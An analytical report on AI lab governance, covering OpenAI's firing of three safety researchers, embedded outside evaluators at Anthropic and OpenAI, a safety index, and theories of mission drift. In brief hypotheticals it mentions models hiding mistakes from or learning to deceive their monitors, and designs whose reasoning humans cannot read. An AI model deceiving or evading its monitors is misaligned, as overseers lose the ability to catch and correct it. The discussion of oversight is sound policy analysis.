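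OpenAI said on 1 October that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini. A week later, the three answered the accusations they had heard, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported.

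| Subject | The researchers' answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's communication with METR, which he says OpenAI gave him orally as the reason | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation | Did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and opened a sensitive email by accident | No details, beyond a reference to policies on "accessing and handling" information |
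| Balesni's work with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Board members and executives knew of it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | No details |
| A rumour that the three leaked to The Information | They deny it and do not know who did | No details |
| A rumour about a shared board-level memo | Nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, and they call it a mistaken assumption | No details |

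Wang's account is the easiest to check because OpenAI should have a record of each step. She says the executive's emails arrived mixed with her own, that IT failed to act on her request to remove the access, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening the wrong email. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts depend more on what their managers had allowed, which may have been unclear even at the time. Korbak and OpenAI could both be telling the truth about METR if the company objected to a particular message or channel rather than to the contact itself.

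OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it has not disclosed what information the researchers shared, who received it, or which rules they broke. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI may have good reason to withhold the details, since describing leaked information can spread it further. But without them, the researchers cannot answer specific accusations, and their former colleagues cannot tell which conversations with outsiders could now get them fired.

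Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The evidence for Balesni's view is mostly circumstantial. Two of the three had helped investigate the company's most embarrassing incident, and all three worked on safety. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, withheld judgement on the dismissals but thought the law probably shouldn't protect employees who give information to a private safety organisation.

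OpenAI had faced a similar dispute earlier in the year. It fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by KFGO, a radio station. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". In both cases the company cited misconduct, the employees suspected another motive, and outsiders could not tell which was right. Two disputed cases are too few to establish that OpenAI punishes dissent, but they might reasonably worry an employee deciding whether to object to a launch.

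### What the letter asked for

Korbak, Wang and Balesni made three requests in their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or narrow the auditors' access.
- It should not go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor.
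- It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out how they may work with outside safety groups.

The second request concerns chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Developers read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described this monitoring as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and Korbak had investigated why it had become harder in models like Astra. A different design might let a model reason in a form that people cannot read. The researchers wanted all the labs to agree on limits, because a company that gave up an unreadable but more capable design might fall behind a rival that used it.

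OpenAI could have met the third request in an afternoon by writing a page of rules. The rules would also have protected the company, because nobody could then have claimed that the norms were unclear. The researchers asked OpenAI to circulate their letter internally. They had reason to expect sympathy from employees, since by their count 394 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

OpenAI answered with an internal memo and its public statement. Press coverage mentions no reply from any of the three bodies, though the committee may have answered privately. OpenAI has not said whether the committee's approval right covers dismissing the contact for an outside audit. If that counts only as a personnel matter, management does not need the committee's approval to remove the people the committee relies on for information.

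### Two resignations and a decision to stay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that public attention to AI risk surged.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, but judged current models low-risk and stayed at the company. These views are consistent, because someone can think that this year's models are safe to release and that models five years from now could kill everyone. The second belief might be the reason to keep working on alignment. Hubinger and Coxon seem to have disagreed less about the size of the danger than about whether a person who believes in it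 should work at Anthropic.

Anthropic's leaders also said publicly that AI was moving too fast. In September, Dario Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", and in early December he proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic can cite these proposals as evidence that it takes the danger seriously, but they do not fully answer Coxon, because a company can propose a limit and still develop AI as fast as the law allows.

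David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports the company's response that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because the job offered a wider view of safety testing than most employees have. But "broken" could describe anything from rushed paperwork to hidden test results, and one delayed model does not show that the culture is healthy.

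### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its last weeks before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Models can be dangerous before they are released, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs, which a tester with access only to the model cannot examine. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Still, the breach happened in July, too early for any test of Astra in its final form to have prevented it.

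#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It compared the evaluators to the bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The company gave the six METR staff equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove certain information.

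The first results came out on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic kept its promise not to interfere with conclusions, though a company with a veto might well have blocked this one so close to its share sale.

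METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to report that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

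When a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report. White summarised METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. White also wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

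The finding shows why redaction matters. A factor of two is important to legislators who want to know whether AI research is speeding up dangerously, but METR was very uncertain about how much of it came from AI. Another expert might interpret the same evidence differently, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways. Without that material, legislators can only decide how far to trust METR. They still know more than they would from Anthropic's own report, because METR, unlike Anthropic, was not selling shares that month.

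#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The assessors were METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in some detail.

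| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | Its own risk assessments | Two reports | One report |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
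| Veto | None over conclusions | None over conclusions, but OpenAI must confirm claims that rest only on staff conversations | No results about internal-only models |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, including requests for access that OpenAI refused |

The most important restriction bars Transluce from publishing findings about models used only inside OpenAI. Suppose Transluce finds in December that one of these models is hiding its mistakes from the company's monitors. It would give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which could order a fix or halt the model's release. That is a real check, and a better use of the committee than most outsiders could have hoped for in October. But because Transluce could not publish the result, the public might never hear of the problem.

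Apollo's rule on conversations has a similar effect. If an engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a manager had switched off a monitor to save time, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and its employees from careless quotation. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation, though Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI did so.

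METR's work at OpenAI is narrower but goes deeper. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, under which METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that OpenAI's own monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run but needs a new agreement to move on to another. Goodfire is a weaker outside check because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, The Information reported, but Goodfire turned it down.

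These terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. Transluce explicitly says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of promises that AI companies had signed. Mowshowitz worried that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, but he was glad it had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow up with broader and deeper access in early 2027, so the pilot could still become what Altman described.

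The redaction terms differ less than the access terms. On paper, Apollo has slightly better protection than METR has at Anthropic, because OpenAI agreed not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. METR's advantage is its broad access at Anthropic, which lets it notice when the company should have asked a different question. An evaluator with a fixed scope is limited to the question the company agreed to.

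#### Who pays

For the pilot, Transluce accepts only computing costs, equipment and desks from OpenAI. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or report. An evaluator that expects years of such work has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frightened those clients could lose it more than one contract.

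### Brockman, cybersecurity products and safety

OpenAI's senior executives reportedly had a dispute of their own. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* opens with an August phone call in which Greg Brockman told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, had held the job for eight months. Her job was revenue, so her removal alone is poor evidence of a dispute over safety. No other outlet appears to have reported who opposed Brockman on safety, which product they objected to, or whether they wanted to delay it.

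Brockman's interest in cybersecurity is much better documented. OpenAI ended its July post about Hugging Face by inviting other companies to apply for access to its models for cyber defence. Fortune (2026) found no evidence for the theory that OpenAI had staged the incident to advertise its models. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) reported that OpenAI was due to host about 300 security leaders at its headquarters on 3 September, and that Brockman was expected to announce wider access for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI released Astra the same day.

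In a blog post quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, Brockman conceded that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities and said it was strengthening its safety requirements. The next day he told CNBC that executive departures at OpenAI were not unusual and simply attracted more scrutiny than departures elsewhere.

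Selling cyber defence can serve safety, because hospitals and water companies need to find their weaknesses before attackers do. But attackers can use the same model to find those weaknesses, so the people who sell it and the people who test it will sometimes want different release dates. The public evidence does not yet establish what a showdown between them was about or who won, though it is plausible that one took place.

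### Whether to leave

On 8 October, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The dismissed researchers instead urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", which is hard to do after resigning.

There is a good case for Bengio's advice. Safety researchers help a lab sell its models, since each flaw they fix removes a reason for delay, and their presence reassures customers, recruits and legislators. If they think the lab is racing towards a catastrophe, they are helping it do so. They are also bound by confidentiality and, after October, may be less sure which outside experts they can talk to. Under the new evaluation agreements, they would lose less influence by leaving. A researcher who moves to METR or Apollo may be able to return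 to a lab with the right to publish, though OpenAI's programme includes cooling-off periods and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts.

The strongest argument for staying is that a lab's employees can change a model while it is still in training. Evaluators can report that a model has learned to deceive its monitors, but someone at the company has to retrain it. Employees also notice things that no evaluator would think to ask about. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else", and Korbak and Balesni's work on monitoring is a fair example. METR's six days at OpenAI would probably have produced less without an insider like Korbak to explain the systems.

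Much of the disagreement comes down to a few questions on which researchers in different jobs may reasonably reach different answers.

#### Whether insiders change decisions

At OpenAI, Saachi Jain's safety team got GPT-6.1 Astra delayed, while the Superalignment team spent months asking for computing power it did not get. A researcher who can block a launch has much more reason to stay than one whose papers product managers ignore. Staff can gauge their own influence by listing the objections they raised in the past year and counting how many changed a decision, leaving out those a manager heard politely before releasing the model anyway.

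#### Who would take the job

Suppose a tester raises four serious objections a year and managers act on two. If she left, her replacement would raise three, and managers would act on one. She changes two decisions a year, but only one of those changes depends on her staying. Neither would depend on it if the replacement were just as careful and persuasive, and both would if the company left the job empty.

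This calculation changes when many people leave together. If every safety-minded employee followed Bengio's advice, the lab would have to replace them with people it had not convinced, and might test its next models less well. But a lab that lost its whole safety staff in a month might be unable to follow its own safety framework or keep its customers' trust. Leaving alone and leaving together therefore need separate arguments. Before resigning, a researcher who hopes for a mass exit should find out whether colleagues would join.

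#### What equity does to judgement

Anthropic thinks an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates. Yet Anthropic pays its own safety researchers partly in Anthropic shares. They could still be right about the risk, but the company's rule for outsiders implies that owning shares can bias judgement.

Equity can bias a researcher's judgment in two ways. Suppose a researcher has $8 million in vested shares and another $4 million that will vest over the next two years. Resigning today would cost her $4 million, which gives her a reason to find arguments for staying. She also has a reason to believe that no long pause is necessary, because a pause that cut the share price by a quarter would cost her $3 million. If she resigned and kept the vested shares, she would no longer have a reason to argue for staying, but a pause would still cost her $2 million. Selling the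 shares or giving them away would make her more impartial than leaving the company would.

People who leave have interests too. A former employee who joins a rival, raises money for a nonprofit or becomes known as a critic may later find it hard to admit that the lab has improved. Colleagues with no shares and no public position on the lab are better judges than either side, if the researcher can tell them enough without breaching confidentiality.

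#### What outsiders learn from an exit

Coxon's resignation reached people who will never read a risk assessment, but it gave them less to check than METR's reports did. An outsider who hears that a lab is irresponsible has to guess whether the speaker saw something alarming or worries more than most people. Hubinger, whose own estimate was higher than 10%, drew the opposite conclusion from Coxon about staying. A specific complaint, like Jan Leike's about computing power, would make this easier to judge, but confidentiality may prevent one.

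A public resignation also works only once. Reporters will call a safety lead who resigns in October, but by spring that person's knowledge of the models will be out of date. Someone who stays can warn the committee or a regulator about several releases, though each warning is less visible. Leaving makes most sense for someone who has one important thing to tell the public and little chance of being heard inside the lab.

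### Deciding in advance when to resign

A researcher who stays can reduce the risk of staying too long by writing down what would make her leave. Without such a threshold, each bad decision may look slightly worse than the last but never bad enough to leave over. Dario Amodei, for example, stayed at OpenAI for another year and a half after finding the Microsoft provision that, in his view, betrayed most of the Charter. He may have had good reasons, but if he had set a threshold beforehand, he would at least have had to state them.

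The threshold has to describe something the researcher will be able to observe. "If OpenAI stops caring about safety" is useless because she can always find a colleague who cares. "If management releases a model over the written objection of the head of safety" is much better. This autumn's disputes show how hard it is to write a good threshold. Someone who resolved in September to leave unless OpenAI gave evaluators employee-like access by the end of the year would have to decide whether a six-week pilot and an intention to expand it were close enough. A threshold that specified the number of evaluators, the models they must see and their right to publish would leave less room for wishful thinking.

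It also matters who judges whether the threshold has been crossed. A researcher at Anthropic might have resolved to leave if a model crossed the early warning threshold for automated research and the company carried on as before. In November, METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed it, but Anthropic had not concluded that they had. Her condition for leaving would not have been met if she relied on Anthropic's assessment, and if she relied on METR's, she would have had to decide whether "plausible" was enough.

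Keeping the threshold private protects her from retaliation and makes it harder for managers to stay just short of it. But a secret threshold cannot change what the company does. If she tells her manager, it becomes a condition for staying, as Amodei's demands were, and the company can decide whether keeping her is worth meeting it. The company is more likely to delay a launch if the whole testing team shares the condition and management believes they would leave.

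A threshold can also make her resign when she should stay. The company might cross it in a week when only she understands a dangerous flaw, or for a reason she did not foresee and would have accepted. She can allow for this by giving herself two weeks after the crossing to decide whether to leave, together with a trusted friend who owns no shares in the lab. If she decides to stay, she should write down what she has learned since she set the threshold. If the only new fact is that her shares are worth more, she should probably leave.

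## What comparisons across companies show

A researcher deciding whether to stay at a lab mostly has that lab's own record to judge by, but she could compare labs to see whether governance structures make a difference. If they do, labs with a body that can put safety ahead of profit should, on average, test more carefully and keep more of their promises. The two labs with such bodies do get the best safety ratings, but there are too few labs, and too many other differences between them, to conclude that the structures are the reason.

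### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

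| Company | Body meant to put the mission first | Overall score | Governance grade | Average of the other five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust that elects most directors | 2.66 (C+) | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints directors and can halt releases | 2.28 (C) | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | None | 2.01 (C) | C- | 2.0 |
| Meta | None | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | None | 0.65 (F) | F | 0.5 |

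The last column uses the published letter grades, which the institute seems to round down, so its figures are slightly low. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), scored higher than xAI. DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) scored lowest. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition and missed a C+ in this one by 0.02 points. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling far more capable AI.

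The reviewers saw evidence up to 3 June 2026, so their grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers or the arrival of embedded evaluators.

#### Whether scores follow legal structure

Anthropic and OpenAI ranked in the top two, as would be expected if their governance structures work. This result is partly circular, because one of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. But the five labs rank in the same order when the governance domain is excluded, so that indicator alone does not explain the ranking.

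Chance might explain why Anthropic and OpenAI ranked in the top two. If structure made no difference and the five labs were ranked at random, this would still happen one time in ten. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so Anthropic's reputation for caution could have raised its marks in every domain.

Legal structure does not explain the rest of the ranking well. Google DeepMind, whose parent can overrule it, is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI. Meta and xAI each have a controlling founder, yet Meta's score is twice xAI's. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was still among the companies with the worst grades in December 2025. By July it had climbed to fourth place, although Mark Zuckerberg had not given up any votes. The reviewers gave Meta credit for a more detailed safety framework and more testing, which a controlling founder can order as easily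 as any other leader.

Anthropic is a poor test of whether structure matters because its founders chose their own rules. They had left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, and would probably have published detailed safety tests even in an ordinary corporation. OpenAI is a better test because its leaders tried and failed to end the nonprofit's control in 2024, so its structure reflects their current wishes much less. OpenAI's small lead over Google DeepMind suggests that structure has a modest effect, if any, though the two companies differ in many other ways.

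#### What the ratings reward

The index relies mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor safety. If two labs run the same test and only one publishes the result, that lab will get the better grade. The institute cannot assess how well labs protect their models' weights from theft, for example, because labs rarely disclose this information.

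The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps directly because the institute counts it as one of the 37 indicators. xAI had responded for every earlier edition but did not respond for this one, and it fell three places.

The whistleblowing grades show how a good written policy can mislead. Meta's policy for employees who report problems scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They could do this only because those cases had become public.

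The Future of Life Institute is not neutral either. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Another of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and the institute lists that call among its own projects. This advocacy could lead the institute to grade the whole industry harshly. It is less likely to change the order of the leading labs, although companies also earn marks for supporting safety laws, which could affect their ranking.

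Small gaps in the scores mean little. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. If three experts graded each domain, and one of them had graded Google DeepMind a full grade higher in every domain, its score would have been 0.33 points higher, putting it ahead of OpenAI.

Google DeepMind replied to the previous edition, in December 2025, only in general terms. In a statement that disputed none of the grades, a spokesperson said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Hans India's *Global AI Leaders Fail to Meet Key Safety Standards, New Report Warns*.

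### Promises that four companies weakened

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. The same four companies dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

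One of these four companies has a trust, one a foundation, one a parent company and one a controlling founder. None of these arrangements kept the pause pledge intact, which suggests a shared cause, most likely competition. Anthropic and OpenAI might still have kept the pledge longer or weakened it less than they would have without their structures. Checking this would require dating each change at all four companies and comparing how much each one conceded.

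A simple count of kept promises would be easy to misread because some promises are harder to keep than others. A lab that keeps nine of ten easy promises, such as publishing a policy, scores 90%, while a lab that keeps one of two hard promises scores only 50% but may have given up far more revenue. The count would also be misleading for companies that promise little. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, have never published a safety framework, so they had few promises to break.

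### Why scholars expect missions to drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adapts their argument to AI labs.

Suppose a clean factory has thousands of small shareholders, and a bidder who plans to make more money by polluting offers them $110 for each $100 share. Most would rather keep the factory clean, but each knows that one small sale will hardly affect the outcome. They feel little responsibility for the pollution, so they take the extra $10, and the bidder wins. Directors who see this coming adopt the polluting plan themselves to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

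Hart and Zingales suggested protecting a company's mission by writing it into the charter, giving some shares extra votes, or installing a board like a charitable foundation's. All three take power away from ordinary shareholders, and Anthropic and OpenAI have used versions of them.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, in an article published two weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI. He argued that because labs need so much money, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". In earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk, he argued more broadly against relying on directors to protect the public. Investors appoint most directors, and companies often tie directors' pay to the share price, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first whatever the company's stated purpose.

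#### Employees and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI guarded against the wrong people. They limited the power of shareholders but gave valuable stakes to employees and technology suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". A dissatisfied shareholder can usually only complain or sell, whereas engineers can walk out and a supplier can withhold computing power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

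Owning shares also changes what employees want. An engineer who earns only a salary gains little if a risky launch doubles the company's value, and may lose her job if it goes badly. If she also owns $5 million in shares, the same launch could make her another $5 million. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so many of its employees stood to lose a lot of money when the board dismissed Altman.

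The events of November 2023 fit this argument, though the chapter's account of them is openly speculative. The behaviour of OpenAI's staff in 2026 fits it less well. Employees whose shares were worth far more than in 2023 pressed the company to support stricter laws, and hundreds of them reportedly signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a statement takes little effort, and none of this required employees to accept a lower share price. But if owning shares reliably turned staff against caution, so many would hardly have asked for a way to slow down.

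The chapter considers two ways to correct these incentives. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had accidents. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, and three years would be too short if the danger took ten to appear. Alternatively, a lab could pay employees in cash raised through unusual loans, including one that the lender forgives if the lab meets its social goals and another that converts to shares if the founders abandon the mission. Few investors would lend the enormous sums a lab needs on such terms.

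Anthropic's initial public offering brought in the dispersed shareholders that Hart and Zingales had in mind. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders' votes should still defeat a hostile bidder. Going public may even reduce the influence of equity on employees, because once they are free to sell, they no longer need to keep most of their wealth in the company whose models they test.

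### Guardians who do too much

Two Harvard scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), give the best reply to the theory of drift in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They agree that people appointed to protect a mission may give in to investors. But they argue that these guardians can also go too far in protecting it, because nobody can replace them and nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission well. In the worst case, the guardians harm both the investors and the mission.

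The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever ran operations and finances. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The next year Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely.

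Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman and nearly wiped out the value of the investors' stakes. All but one of those directors then left the board, and several safety-minded researchers later left to work on rival ventures. Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic has avoided such a crisis perhaps because a large enough majority of shareholders can remove its trust's powers. But that arrangement also makes it harder for the trustees to protect anyone other than investors.

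This warning is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had guardians of this kind, and they base their argument on two crises. They note that the Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about 20 years. Some of those settlements may have been successes for the mission, but outsiders cannot count them. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

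OpenAI's crisis doesn't settle the disagreement, because both theories explain it. The directors acted hastily and lost, as Fried and Reiter would expect, and they lost to employees and a supplier with money at stake, as the Harvard Law Review chapter would predict. A better test is how guardians use their power in ordinary years. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, according to its chair. The committee seems neither to have surrendered nor overreached, but outsiders know too little about the delays to tell whether they mattered.

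Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two labs can do much for the public, since rivals will take up any profitable project that a careful lab abandons. This is one reason they expect OpenAI's current directors to hold back. If Fried and Reiter are right, guardians are most useful for risks that a lab creates regardless of what its rivals do, such as a poorly isolated test.

### Evidence from other industries

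Foundations control several large and successful companies. The charitable trust behind The Hershey Company holds about 80% of the votes, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the drug maker's directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research finding that foundation-owned companies do relatively well financially, but it gives no effect sizes. Some of the findings it reports favour keeping foundation directors separate from the company's managers, while others suggest that companies do best when those directors think of themselves as owners.

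These results apply poorly to AI labs. Hershey's trust uses its income to support a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for medical research and other good causes. Both need the company to make money, so mission and profit rarely conflict. In contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's mission may require it to stop a product that would earn billions. Companies such as Patagonia and Bosch are also poor comparisons, because a body responsible for the mission controls them and they have no outside investors to resist it.

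The record of public benefit corporations (PBCs) is not much more helpful. Directors of ordinary American companies already have wide freedom to consider employees or the public, so some scholars think the PBC form adds almost nothing. Fried and Reiter point out that a PBC's directors could give profit a weight of 33% or 20% in a decision. The Delaware statute would also let them choose 90%. A comparison of PBCs with ordinary companies would therefore mix directors who use their freedom to give profit less weight with directors who ignore it. No earlier PBC has faced financial pressure comparable to Anthropic's either, since the company's listing was set to make it the most valuable PBC, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

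Dismissals of chief executives at other companies are also a poor guide to Altman's removal from OpenAI. Boards often remove a chief executive after bad results, and researchers can judge the decision by later profits. OpenAI's directors removed Altman while the business was growing quickly, because they did not trust what he told them. Judging that decision would require knowing whether later directors got more accurate information about safety. Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, was also able to offer jobs to nearly the whole workforce within three days, which a company's main supplier could not do in most industries.

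### Who stays and who leaves

Staff retention might reveal a problem before a model causes harm, but the available figures are hard to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety researchers, and xAI lost half of its founders. These figures cover small groups over different periods, and Kokotajlo was a critic counting former colleagues.

A retention rate from an investor or recruitment firm would also be weak evidence. Such firms often work from online profiles, which rarely separate safety researchers from other engineers, and an investor may own shares in a lab it ranks. Retention can also be high when employees are unhappy, because unvested shares give them a financial reason to stay. OpenAI's old exit agreements also gave unhappy employees a financial reason to stay quiet.

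More useful figures would compare safety researchers with other researchers of similar seniority at the same lab, year by year. If 30% of the safety team and 28% of the other researchers left in a year, the lab probably has a general problem with retention. If the figures were 30% and 10%, the gap would be a reason to ask the safety team why so many left. The lab would also need to report where people went, since a researcher who moves to an outside evaluator may still be working on the same models.

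### Records that would allow a better test

Writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's lawyers called the company's trust "a kind of modest experiment." The experiment has one subject and no comparison group, and Anthropic keeps most of the results private. Researchers can't create more labs to enlarge the sample, but they could compare the many decisions each lab makes in a year.

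Each lab would need to log serious safety objections before anyone knows how they will turn out. An entry would give the planned release date, the date of the objection, the job of the person who raised it, the decision, who made it and why. The log would have to include objections that managers overruled and unannounced delays, because most of these are missing from the public record. Embedded evaluators could hold the logs and publish only totals to protect trade secrets.

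Totals alone could still mislead. Suppose staff at one lab raise 40 objections in a year and change ten decisions, while staff at another raise ten and change five. The second lab looks more responsive, at 50% against 25%, but its employees may have stopped raising objections they expected to lose. Evaluators could check for this by counting the problems discovered after release and finding out how many of them employees had noticed beforehand. They should also rate how serious each objection was without knowing which lab it came from.

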